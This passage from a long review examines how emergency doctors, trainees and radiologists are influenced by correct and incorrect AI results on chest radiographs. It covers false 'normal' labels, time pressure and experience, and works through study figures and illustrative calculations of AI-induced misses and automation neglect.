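The order in which people see the advice may also explain part of the disagreement. In an experiment summarised in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people given more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. Rosbach and colleagues describe an experiment on predicting students' performance in which time limits made people less able to move away from the AI's initial suggestion. Both results make sense if reconsidering takes time. A rushed doctor who has already diagnosed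 a pneumothorax would then tend to keep that diagnosis, whereas one who saw "No Finding Detected" first would tend to keep to that result.

### Interruptions, fatigue and a queue of patients

Emergency clinicians also face interruptions. Radović, Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *A global and local perspective of interruption frequency*, cite observations of up to 23 interruptions an hour in fields such as emergency medicine and intensive care. In their own experiment, 150 participants searched for a letter E among Fs on a background that resembled a mammogram, and sometimes had to stop to classify a number as odd or even. Directly after an interruption, they were less accurate when the E was present, but not when it was absent.

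This experiment involved no AI, but it suggests how an interruption could make a false "normal" result more harmful. People remember little about which parts of an image they have already searched, so a doctor returning to a film may have to start again. With the AI result still on the screen, the doctor could easily accept it instead of repeating the search. This is a guess, and the prescribing experiment described earlier is evidence against it, since interruptions did not increase reliance on the software.

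None of these experiments compared rested readers with tired ones, or day shifts with night shifts. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their countdown did not reproduce poor sleep or other sources of clinical stress. They also note that pathologists' deadlines usually come from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit on each one.

The same is true of emergency departments, and it may affect which films doctors rush. A countdown limits every film equally, but a doctor with a queue can choose which ones to read quickly. AI-negative films are the obvious choice, and the radiologists in Shin and colleagues' study saved time on these films without any imposed limit. A countdown experiment could therefore underestimate how much a busy shift changes the reading of these films.

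No published experiment appears to have tested how emergency clinicians read chest films under a time limit when the AI wrongly reports no abnormality. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* comes closest. It examined how emergency clinicians used AI support when they had limited time to decide, but they were not reading chest films.

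## Are emergency doctors and trainees more easily misled than radiologists?

In the main experiment comparing these groups, emergency and internal medicine physicians accepted wrong advice about chest radiographs more often than radiologists did. They also rejected correct advice more often, which suggests that they were worse at judging the advice, not just more willing to follow it. A doctor may agree with a false "normal" label because they trust the software or because the disease is too subtle for them to see, and few studies distinguish between these causes.

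### Eight patients, two wrong diagnoses

For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians, 80 in internal medicine and 47 in emergency medicine, from hospitals in the US and Canada. Each physician diagnosed eight patients online, using a chest radiograph, a short clinical history and advice that listed findings and a main diagnosis. For each physician, the researchers picked two of the eight patients at random and gave wrong advice on only those two.

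Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Participants rated the advice and then gave their own diagnosis.

| Group | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Rejected both wrong diagnoses | Accepted both wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
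| Radiologists | 90.5% | 50.4% | 39 of 138 (28.3%) | 38 of 138 (27.5%) |
| Internal and emergency medicine | 75.3% | 37.8% | 22 of 127 (17.3%) | 53 of 127 (41.7%) |

The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was about as large for radiologists as for the other physicians. The published gaps were 40.1% and 37.5%, read here as percentage points. The accuracy figures for wrong advice are calculated from the number of physicians who rejected both, one or neither of their two wrong diagnoses, and the figures for right advice add the published gaps to these. Nobody read the films without advice, so the experiment cannot show how many of the wrong answers replaced a diagnosis the physician would have got right alone.

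Physicians were scored as correct if they agreed with right advice or disagreed with wrong advice, so the table also shows how often they agreed. Radiologists agreed with about 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, compared with 75% and 62% for the other physicians. Across all eight patients, radiologists agreed about 80% of the time and the other physicians about 72%.

*Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers' summary of the experiment, describes over-reliance as more pronounced in the internal and emergency physicians. These physicians did follow more of the wrong advice than radiologists, but they followed less of the advice overall. Their main difficulty was telling right advice from wrong, as their ratings also suggest. On a seven-point scale, radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than right advice, while the internal and emergency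 physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower.

Scoring accuracy by agreement also makes the figures less exact than they look. A physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis was marked correct even after naming a different wrong one, while a physician who accepted the wrong diagnosis with a slight modification was marked wrong, even if the modification was an important finding.

#### Are some doctors especially gullible?

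Luck alone would lead many physicians to accept both wrong diagnoses, because each had only two chances to reject wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who accepted both "susceptible". If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, about 34 of the 138 would accept both, and 38 did. By the same reasoning, 49 of the other physicians would accept both, and 53 did.

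The experiment is therefore weak evidence that some doctors consistently defer to advice, and its two wrong diagnoses per person are too few to identify any who do. Such doctors may still exist. The Japanese radiologist whose answers matched the simulated AI display on about 95% of films looks like one.

#### Was any of the wrong advice a false "normal"?

The article does not identify any of the wrong diagnoses as "normal". One of the eight films was normal, so the wrong advice on it must have been a false alarm. The researchers also gave participants plausible findings to support each wrong diagnosis, which a "No Finding Detected" label does not do. It is safest to treat the results as evidence about wrong diagnoses in general.

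Two of the cases are still relevant to a false "normal" because they tested whether physicians knew to check behind the heart and at the lung apices, where readers often overlook disease. Accuracy on both cases fell sharply when the advice was wrong. A doctor who does not routinely check those areas is unlikely to catch an AI false negative there, even if they are very sceptical of the software.

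### The same advice from "Dr. S. Johnson"

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they believed it came from the AI. But they diagnosed about as accurately with either label, as did the internal and emergency physicians. Radiologists can evidently express doubts about AI and still follow it, so asking doctors whether they trust a tool is a poor way to measure its influence on them.

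The term "automation bias" may be too narrow for this result. If a wrong diagnosis does equal damage whether it seems to come from software or from a colleague, some of the damage comes from deference to any advice. An experiment that compares only aided and unaided reading would make all of it look like automation bias. In an emergency department, a radiographer's note that a film looks clear might mislead the treating doctor in much the same way as an AI label.

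The experiment does not rule out a smaller effect specific to AI. Among the internal and emergency physicians, the effect of the source was fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.08). In the breast screening study described earlier, second readers corrected a wrong first opinion more often when it came from AI than when it came from a human.

The online advice also differed from a real colleague's. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking for help, and can then discuss it. An AI result may be on the screen before the doctor has formed any view, and the doctor can't ask how carefully the left apex was checked.

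### Arrows on correct advice

Two years later, the researchers gave the same eight cases to 117 internal medicine and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). This time all of the advice was correct. On half of each physician's cases, arrows on the film pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis.

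The arrows raised the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). Radiologists had less room to improve, and their 3.4-point gain could be due to chance. When the advice had arrows and was labelled as coming from AI, the internal and emergency physicians reached 86.8% accuracy. This was close to the 88.0% that radiologists reached with advice without arrows, labelled as coming from "Dr. S. Johnson".

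These figures, too, measure agreement with the advice. Because the advice was always correct, a physician who agreed every time without opening a film would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped physicians recognise disease they would otherwise have doubted, or they may simply have made the advice more persuasive. The results would look the same in either case, so a study would need to include wrong advice to distinguish them.

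The experiment provides even less evidence about negative results, because Gaube and colleagues had to exclude the normal film from the analysis, as it had nothing for an arrow to mark. Similarly, an AI that has missed a pneumothorax cannot direct an inexperienced reader to the place where they need help.

### More experience, less damage from wrong suggestions

The clearest evidence that experience offers some protection comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale of suspicion with help from a simulated AI. The AI's suggestions were correct on the first ten mammograms and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

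| Experience | Correct ratings with right suggestion | Correct ratings with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a department that audited only such cases might conclude that experience no longer mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Thomas Dratsch, the lead author, told RSNA that the team had not expected such an effect on highly experienced readers.

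If the percentages in the table refer to the 40 later mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of them correctly overall, the very experienced ones rated about 71% correctly, and the simulated AI's suggestions were right for 70%. The inexperienced radiologists did worse than the simulated AI because they followed most of its wrong suggestions and did not follow some of the right ones.

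None of the radiologists rated the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the gradient may reflect skill instead of deference. An inexperienced radiologist might have chosen the wrong category unaided. Dratsch and colleagues also found the statistically significant difference in how far readers shifted towards wrong suggestions when the suggested category was too high. That is a false alarm, and the gradient may be different when the AI is falsely reassuring.

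The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the tool. This may have made all three groups easier to mislead, but because all three saw them, it does not by itself explain why some groups were misled more than others. However, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave attentive readers more warning than a good commercial product would.

Gaube and colleagues' two experiments suggest that errors lower people's opinion of an AI. Physicians who had received both right and wrong advice rated the AI's correct, unmarked advice at 4.96 out of 7, compared with 5.28 among those who had received only right advice. Ratings of advice attributed to a human hardly differed between the two groups. But the radiologists in the first experiment followed the AI as often as the human despite rating it lower, so a lower opinion of an AI may not protect a reader from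 the AI's next error.

### Do the readers who gain most also lose most?

Inexperienced readers often gain the most when the AI is right. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, had 18 readers at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, look for pneumothorax on 125 inpatient films taken in 2024, 52 of which showed one. The readers first worked without AI, then repeated the task a month later with a commercial Lunit product.

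The table gives the accuracy of each group of three readers as an area under the ROC curve. The AI alone scored 0.965. The last column shows how much of the gap between each group's score and the AI's closed when the group used the AI.

| Readers | Without AI | With AI | Share of gap to AI closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | 44% |
| Senior radiology residents | 0.850 | 0.889 | 34% |
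| Junior radiology residents | 0.777 | 0.864 | 46% |
| Postgraduate-year doctors | 0.711 | 0.832 | 48% |
| Senior radiographers | 0.840 | 0.879 | 31% |
| Junior radiographers | 0.607 | 0.837 | 64% |

The postgraduate-year doctors, who are often the first to assess a film, improved almost five times as much as the radiologists. Much of that difference is because they started further below the AI. They closed 48% of the gap between themselves and the AI, and the radiologists closed 44%, so by that measure the two groups made similar use of it. The junior radiographers moved furthest towards the AI, both in how much they improved and in the share of the gap they closed.

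Ho and colleagues did not separately analyse the films that the AI got wrong. The software was so accurate on this set that following it was usually right, and the readers had no clinical information that might have given them reason to disagree. The results therefore show which readers benefit from an accurate tool, but not which would drop a correct diagnosis because the AI disagreed.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, on 20 brain scans. With real AI software, the three least experienced readers' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% and their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although the drop in specificity could be due to chance.

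In this study, the three readers who gained most from correct marks were also the most affected by false alarms. They confidently called the falsely marked arteries clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the marks in view. The three most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

The researchers did not test readers on aneurysms that the AI had missed. Many of the readers were not very worried about missed aneurysms and assumed that the developers had tuned the software for high sensitivity. That assumption would make a false negative more dangerous.

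#### Why a false "normal" may work differently

An AI-negative result can make a reader miss a diagnosis only if the reader would otherwise have made it. Suppose 1,000 films show a pneumothorax and the AI finds 870 of them. A strong reader finds 80% of pneumothoraces unaided and a weak reader finds 50%, and neither tends to miss the same films as the AI. Both readers adopt the AI's answer in half of the cases where they disagree with it.

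If both readers defer to the AI equally often, the weak reader gains more diagnoses and loses fewer. The strong reader gains 87 (870 × 0.2 × 0.5) and loses 52 (130 × 0.8 × 0.5), while the weak reader gains about 218 (870 × 0.5 × 0.5) and loses about 33 (130 × 0.5 × 0.5). To lose as many diagnoses as the strong reader, the weak reader would have to defer to the AI on 80% of the pneumothoraces that they had found and the AI had missed.

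Less skilled doctors can therefore be easier to mislead and yet have fewer misses caused by the AI. This does not make them safer, because in this example the weak reader misses 315 pneumothoraces in total with AI, compared with 165 for the strong reader.

An older study of lung cancer screening films hints that radiologists may benefit especially from negative AI results. In *AI-based improvement in lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues found that radiology residents recommended CT for 70.2% of patients with a visible cancer when using AI, up from 54.7% without it. Radiologists improved mainly by recommending fewer unnecessary CTs, which fell from 16.4% to 11.7% of cancer-free patients.

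Residents presumably improved because the AI marked cancers they would have missed. The radiologists may have improved partly by dropping their own suspicions when the AI marked nothing. That habit spares healthy patients a scan, but it would also lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer the AI missed.

### Skill, seniority, confidence and attitude

Rank is only a rough guide to how well someone reads films. In the Taiwanese study, the senior radiographers scored 0.840 unaided, compared with 0.711 for the postgraduate-year doctors and 0.850 for the senior radiology residents. On these scores, the postgraduate-year doctors would need more protection from AI errors than the senior radiographers.

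Years of experience may improve accuracy mainly when they include practice at reading chest radiographs. In Gaube and colleagues' first experiment, radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate, but years of experience made no significant difference among internal and emergency physicians. A decade in emergency medicine can make a doctor much better at resuscitation but only slightly better at finding a nodule behind the heart.

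Even among radiologists, years of experience did not reliably predict how much AI changed a reader's accuracy in a study by Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*. The 140 radiologists in the study read chest films with and without a real AI model's predictions. Specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools were not reliable predictors either.

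Radiologists' unaided accuracy did not predict how much AI helped them either. A radiologist who misses a pneumothorax through a momentary lapse will probably find it on a second reading, with or without AI. If researchers measure both skill and improvement on the same films, that radiologist seems to be a poor reader whom the AI has helped. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another, the apparent link between poor unaided reading and greater benefit disappeared.

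This does not contradict the Taiwanese results. Ho and colleagues compared readers by job and seniority, not by how they happened to score in the first session, and their readers ranged from new radiographers to qualified radiologists. Yu and colleagues' participants were all radiologists, so they probably differed less in skill than Ho's readers did. Clinicians who read radiographs in emergency departments vary more in skill than a group made up only of radiologists.

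Confidence differs from skill, though the two often go together. In *Assessing the accuracy and certainty in interpreting chest X-rays*, Satia, Bashagha and colleagues (2013) gave hospital doctors ten chest films, each with a short history, and no AI. Consultants and specialist registrars (senior trainees) scored highest and felt most certain, while junior trainees felt least certain. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were also less confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

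Low confidence is a plausible reason why trainees follow wrong advice. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, people switched to the system's wrong answer far more often when they had guessed than when they had felt certain. But doctors can also use low confidence as a warning. Both groups in Gaube and colleagues' first experiment were less confident when their diagnoses were wrong, so a doctor who agrees with a "normal" label but still feels unsure has some reason to ask for another opinion.

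In the 2023 experiment, radiologists were also 0.32 points more confident on a seven-point scale when they thought correct advice came from AI rather than a human. Internal and emergency physicians showed almost no difference. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may see an AI's agreement as more independent confirmation, since software might examine an image differently from a person. If so, when the AI and the clinician miss the same disease, the AI's result might falsely reassure a radiologist more than an internal or emergency physician.

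Doctors' attitudes to AI have not reliably predicted how they use it. In Gaube and colleagues' first experiment, neither attitude to AI nor self-reported knowledge of it significantly predicted who would accept wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* reports that in Lee and colleagues' lung cancer experiment in Seoul, expertise, experience with AI, knowledge of it and attitudes towards it had no significant effect on how well readers performed with its help. That experiment had only 30 readers, however, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

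Doctors trained in how AI works can still be misled by it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy. Such training can teach a doctor that software misses pneumothoraces, but the doctor must still be able to recognise one on the film.

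## Does AI help emergency chest reading overall, once its errors are counted?

In simulations, emergency doctors and trainees read chest radiographs more accurately on average with AI than without it. If the test includes films that the AI got wrong, that average already reflects the diagnoses readers missed because of those errors, but it does not show how many they missed. With a good tool, average accuracy can rise even if readers miss every abnormality that the AI missed.

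### Gains among frontline doctors

Lyell, Dinh and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in 2025, as part of *CXR AI in ED*, a Macquarie University project to evaluate the commercial tool Annalise CXR. They recruited 200 junior and senior doctors from five Sydney emergency departments, according to *The Sydney Hospital Using AI to Improve Diagnoses Under Pressure* (Thomson, 2025). Each doctor diagnosed 18 patients from a chest film and a description of the symptoms, and saw the AI's findings for a random half of the patients.

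With AI, the doctors' diagnostic accuracy was 5.9 percentage points higher, or one fewer misdiagnosis for every 17 patients. Doctors with about three years' experience improved most, by 11.8 points. The Medical Republic reports a smaller gain of 3.2 points in decisions about how to manage patients. This gain may be smaller because the right decision often depends on more than the film. For example, a very breathless patient needs admission whether or not the doctor spots the effusion.

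Dinh told Thomson that doctors read 30 or 40 of these films in an average shift, so the tool might prevent two misdiagnoses per shift. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the researchers built the cases around the emergency medicine curriculum, and a real shift has more normal films, where there are fewer errors to prevent. The study's funder, the Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre, had also supported the tool's development.

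Three smaller experiments with real AI and chest films had similar results. Two are the South Korean and Munich studies described at the start. The third is *Evaluation of the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image interpretation* (Novak and colleagues, 2024), in which 18 acute care clinicians at four English hospitals looked for pneumothorax on 395 films. The clinicians read the films between October 2021 and January 2022, first alone and later with a General Electric tool.

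| Study | Readers | Disease | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 7 emergency physicians | Nodule, consolidation or pneumothorax | 62.0%, 68.9% | 88.3%, 91.4% |
| Novak and colleagues | 18 acute care clinicians | Pneumothorax | 66.8%, 78.1% | 93.9%, 95.8% |
| Rudolph and colleagues | 3 residents from other specialties, scores combined | Pneumothorax | 71.4%, 92.8% | Held at 95.3% |

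Specificity did not fall in any of these studies, so the readers were not simply calling more films abnormal. The junior clinicians in the English study improved from 56.0% to 77.7%, almost matching the whole group. All seven South Korean physicians found more disease with AI, with gains of 4 to 9 percentage points. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (2024), the sensitivity of 24 physicians also rose, from 75.7% to 85.6%. All 24 became more accurate overall, but a reader who improves overall can still miss diagnoses on particular films that they would have made without AI.

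The Munich gain looks larger than the others partly because of how Rudolph and colleagues calculated it. They added up the three residents' suspicion scores, so the figures describe a panel rather than a doctor reading alone on a night shift. They also took the sensitivities from smoothed curves, on which sensitivity for nodules that needed a CT scan rose from 72.6% to 95.9%. In the unsmoothed data, the area under the ROC curve rose only from 0.720 to 0.751, which could be chance. The standard for disease was also lenient, since a film counted as positive if two of the three radiologists had any suspicion, even if they rated the finding "unlikely".

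The main figures in all three studies combine films the AI read correctly with films it got wrong. Kim and colleagues recorded each physician's answer to the same film before and after the AI result, so they could have separated the two groups, but they published only the totals.

### The Sydney films with known AI errors

Lyell and colleagues planned for AI errors. Thomson reports that the researchers knew the AI gave a false negative or a false positive on four of the films. With AI on a random half of the films, a typical doctor would have seen about two wrong results, and all 200 doctors together would have seen about 400. By comparison, Bernstein and colleagues' experiment on false "Normal" labels had only 20 readings per condition.

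Neither Thomson nor The Medical Republic gives the doctors' accuracy on those films. The funder's summary, Digital Health CRC's *Evaluating the impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for chest radiograph interpretation*, mentions safety considerations about incorrect AI findings and doctors' experience, but has no figures either. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, describe the AI's effect in the Sydney study as "not always directed correctly", which suggests it sometimes led doctors away from the right answer.

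The overall gain is compatible with very different results on those four films. If the 5.9-point average covers all 18 films and wrong AI findings left accuracy on the four unchanged, accuracy on the other 14 must have risen by 7.6 points. If wrong findings instead lowered accuracy on the four by 20 points, accuracy on the other 14 must have risen by 13.3 points. The AI would then be more helpful when right and more harmful when wrong, with the same average.

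### A study in which the AI was never wrong

Cırıl and colleagues' experiment cannot detect misses caused by the AI, because they used only films that the AI had read correctly. In April 2026, they showed 20 chest films to 231 emergency department physicians in Türkiye. About half were general practitioners, and the rest were emergency medicine residents and specialists. Five films showed an obvious pneumothorax, five a subtle one and ten none. The physicians first judged each film unaided. They then saw the output of hChestXR, the product in Damar and Yaman's study, and decided whether to order a CT scan.

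On the subtle films, physicians diagnosed the pneumothorax unaided in 54.8% of readings. With AI, the "capture rate" was 85.0%, but this measure could not fall below the unaided rate. A pneumothorax counted as captured if the physician either suspected it at first or ordered a CT after seeing the AI result, so a reading still counted as a success if the physician saw the pneumothorax and then changed their mind.

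The survey questions also confused physicians. Their two answers contradicted each other in 30.2% of readings, partly because no option clearly let them say that the AI had persuaded them to order a CT. Across all readings, physicians wanted a CT in 8.1% before seeing the AI output and 26.7% after. When the contradictory answers were excluded, the increase was smaller, from 11.5% to 16.7%.

Readings of the ten films without a pneumothorax suggest how often a false negative from the AI might reassure physicians. The AI correctly marked nothing on these films. In 164 readings, physicians had been unsure and had wanted a CT, and in 57 of those (35%) they dropped it after seeing the unmarked image. They were right to do so, but physicians cannot tell a correct negative from a false one, so they might drop the CT about as often when the AI has missed a pneumothorax. The unmarked image may not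 explain all of these changes. Physicians also dropped the CT in 48 of 208 readings (23%) in which the AI had marked a pneumothorax, perhaps because they now considered the diagnosis settled.

### Four commercial tools and no consistent gain

The main evidence against a general benefit is a 2026 study, described in EMJ, by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read chest films from 1,200 consecutive patients, once without AI and once with each of four commercial tools. They read the films in random order, with at least two weeks between sessions.

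None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For pleural effusions and nodules, several pairings of radiologist and tool were less accurate than the radiologist alone because they produced more false alarms. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, and four felt more confident. With some tools, some radiologists also asked for senior advice less often. Because accuracy did not consistently improve, greater confidence and fewer second opinions may have left some errors less likely to be corrected.

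These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. The readers were radiologists, who usually have less to gain from AI than emergency doctors do. Lemke and colleagues also studied consecutive patients, whereas nearly half of the films in the English study showed a pneumothorax. When disease is uncommon, overall accuracy depends mostly on specificity. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have an effusion, and AI raises a reader's sensitivity by ten percentage points but lowers specificity by one. The reader finds five more effusions but makes nine or ten more false alarms, so overall accuracy falls slightly.

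Some of the false alarms may also have been real findings. The researchers judged the readings against the original clinical reports, with CT results where available. If the AI marked a nodule that the original report had missed, and no CT had shown it, they would have counted a correct reading as an error.

Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that AI will help every reader. It also provides little evidence about misses caused by AI, because the average can stay the same or rise when AI helps readers make some diagnoses but causes them to miss others.

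### How an average gain can hide AI-induced misses

Readers' sensitivity with AI is an average over two groups of patients, those whose disease the AI found and those whose disease it missed:

Aided sensitivity = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here, s is the AI's sensitivity, a is the share of patients readers find when the AI is right, and b is the share they find when it is wrong. If a and b come from unaided readings of the same films, the formula gives unaided sensitivity.

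Suppose 1,000 patients have the disease and the AI's sensitivity is 87%. Ho and colleagues cite 87% as the average for pneumothorax in a 2024 meta-analysis, and Damar and Yaman's more recent figure for a single tool was 90.8%. For illustration, suppose also that AI raises a from 66% to 80% and lowers b from 35% to 20%.

| | AI found the disease (870 patients) | AI missed it (130 patients) | All 1,000 |
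|---|---|---|---|
| Readers find, without AI | 574 | 46 | 620 |
| Readers find, with AI | 696 | 26 | 722 |
| Change | +122 | −20 | +102 |

Sensitivity would rise from 62% to 72%, and more patients would benefit than lose. But readers would also lose 20 of the 46 diagnoses (43%) they could have made despite the AI's errors, and a study that published only the last column would leave out this loss. The effect is stronger than in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, where false labels overturned 18% to 31% of correct readings.

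Suppose the readers defer completely to negative results and lose all 46. They still find 696 patients, so their sensitivity is 7.6 percentage points higher than without AI. Kim and colleagues' physicians gained 6.9 points and the English clinicians about 11. Gains of that size could therefore occur even if readers deferred completely to the AI's false negatives.

The figure of 20 is also a net loss. On a second reading, some readers will find disease that they missed the first time, whatever the AI shows. If they made five new diagnoses this way among the 130 patients, they must have dropped 25 of their original ones for a net loss of 20.

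#### When the losses outweigh the gains

With these changes in a and b, the AI helps overall only if 14 × s is greater than 15 × (1 − s), which requires a sensitivity above about 52%. Some tools fall below that for some findings. In the studies described earlier, ChestView found 40.4% of consolidations, and Fujifilm's software found 44.9% of the smaller pneumothoraces in patients lying down. Cırıl and colleagues cite an older comparison in which commercial tools' sensitivity for small pneumothoraces ranged from 9% to above 85%. The same reader behaviour could therefore help or harm patients overall, depending on which tool their hospital uses.

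A less sensitive tool may also miss more of the disease that readers could have found alone. The illustration assumes that unaided readers find 35% of the disease that the AI misses, but in Damar and Yaman's emergency study the physician found 63% (210 of 333 findings). For every 1,000 findings on CT, the AI missed 270, and the physician found about 170 of those. If the AI's false negatives led the physician to miss as large a share of these as in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the physician would lose 31 to 53 diagnoses. A 14-point gain on the findings that the AI detected would add about 102, so the AI would still help overall, but by a smaller margin.

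Damar and Yaman also simulated fixed rules for combining the physician's reading with the AI's. The physician alone found 62% of the findings. By their counts, a physician who kept all of these and accepted every correct AI mark would have found 90%, though accepting the wrong marks too would have meant more false alarms. With the same AI output, a physician who dropped every finding the AI had not marked, and added none, would have found 45%.

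### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The gains in the South Korean and English studies, about 7 and 11 points, are far smaller than the 28 points that the best of those rules would bring. One reason is automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, as part of an experiment with 227 radiologists, mostly recruited through companies that read scans remotely. Yu and colleagues' analysis of which radiologists benefit from AI used data from the same experiment, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

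The radiologists read chest films from Stanford's hospitals with or without a real AI model's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. For each finding, they estimated the probability that it was present. The researchers compared these estimates with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of the findings have no definitive test. The main analysis covered two broad categories, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and centre of the chest.

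The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their answers 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Having the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, which is encouraging for emergency doctors because they usually know more about the patient than a remote radiologist does.

To explain why the AI did not help, Agarwal and colleagues turned to the 68 radiologists who had read the same films both with and without it. They modelled how these radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading:

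Log-odds after seeing the AI = w₁ × evidence from the AI + w₂ × log-odds from own reading

In this model, w₁ is the weight radiologists give the AI's evidence, expressed as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and w₂ is the weight they give their own reading. An ideal reader would have both weights equal to 1 and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. The researchers define automation bias as w₁ greater than w₂, and automation neglect as w₁ less than w₂. They estimated w₁ at 0.26 and w₂ at 0.88, which is automation neglect. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight an ideal reader would in this model.

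With the likelihood ratio of 0.146 from the earlier example, a negative result should lower a 50% suspicion to 12.7%, but a doctor with these weights would lower it only to about 38%.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists became less accurate when the AI was uncertain, meaning its prediction was not close to 0 or 1. Underweighting the AI cannot by itself explain this, because a reader who adjusts their assessment in the right direction but not far enough should still become somewhat more accurate.

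Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same film. Suppose the AI gives a 40% probability of disease because of a round shadow near the base of the lung, but the radiologist has already recognised the shadow as a nipple. The prediction then adds little or nothing, but a radiologist who takes it as separate evidence will become more suspicious.

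The same mistake can make a false negative more persuasive than it should be. In Nakamura and colleagues' figures for patients lying down, a negative result multiplies the odds of any pneumothorax by about 0.41, but the odds of a small one by 0.58. A doctor who sees a faint line and puts the chance of a small pneumothorax at 50% should therefore lower it to 37%. Using the overall figure would lower it to 29%, because that figure doesn't account for a faint line also being harder for the AI to see.

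Weighted by how common they were, these errors offset the benefits almost exactly. In the quarter or so of readings where the model predicted that AI would help, the radiologists' average error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.042 in the 22.5% of readings where the model predicted harm, and by 0.032 in the remaining half, where the prediction was unclear.

The radiologists became more accurate when the AI put the probability of disease below 20%, the closest equivalent to a "no abnormality" label. But most films with such a low prediction are clear, so making readers less suspicious of all of them improves average accuracy, even if it makes readers more likely to dismiss the few that show disease.

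The experiment is a limited guide to emergency departments. Its readers were radiologists who had no deadline and spent nearly three minutes on each patient. They saw probabilities instead of a label, and the AI was an academic model from 2019. Before starting, they studied the AI's performance and its output for 50 example patients, which may have made them better at judging it than most hospital users.

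### How readers can rely on AI too little and too much

Agarwal and colleagues measured the average weight that radiologists gave the AI across all films, while experiments such as Bernstein and colleagues' focused on films where the AI was wrong. The same readers can both dismiss correct AI results and accept wrong ones. In the illustration above, they missed 174 patients whom the AI had correctly flagged (870 − 696) and dropped 20 diagnoses after false negatives. Some of the 174 would have been hard to confirm even with a mark on the film. But if readers had accepted a fifth of those 174 marks, they would have found about 35 more patients, which is more than the 20 they lost to the AI's errors.

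In Gaube and colleagues' first experiment, internal and emergency physicians rejected about a quarter of the correct advice and accepted more than half of the wrong advice. In Kim and colleagues' study, three-quarters of the abnormal films had an AI score above about 32, and three-quarters of the normal films scored below 9. Physicians who saw these scores called only 68.9% of the abnormal films abnormal, so they must have overruled some correct high scores.

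A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight can still miss a disease because of it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a miss, which means recommending follow-up whenever the probability of disease is above one in three. Suppose the radiologist initially puts the probability at 40% and the AI result is negative. With the estimated weights and the likelihood ratio of 0.146, the probability falls to about 30%, so the radiologist no longer recommends follow-up and misses the disease if the patient has it.

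An ideal reader would have more of these AI-induced misses. If the reader starts at a 70% probability of disease, a negative AI result should lower it to about 25%, and the reader should drop the recommendation to test. A radiologist with the estimated weights would go down only to 56% and keep the recommendation. Keeping it preserves the diagnosis when the AI is wrong, but leads to an unnecessary test when the AI is right, which is more common at that level of suspicion. A single AI-induced miss therefore does not prove automation bias, and a department could prevent all such misses only by ignoring its AI's negative results.

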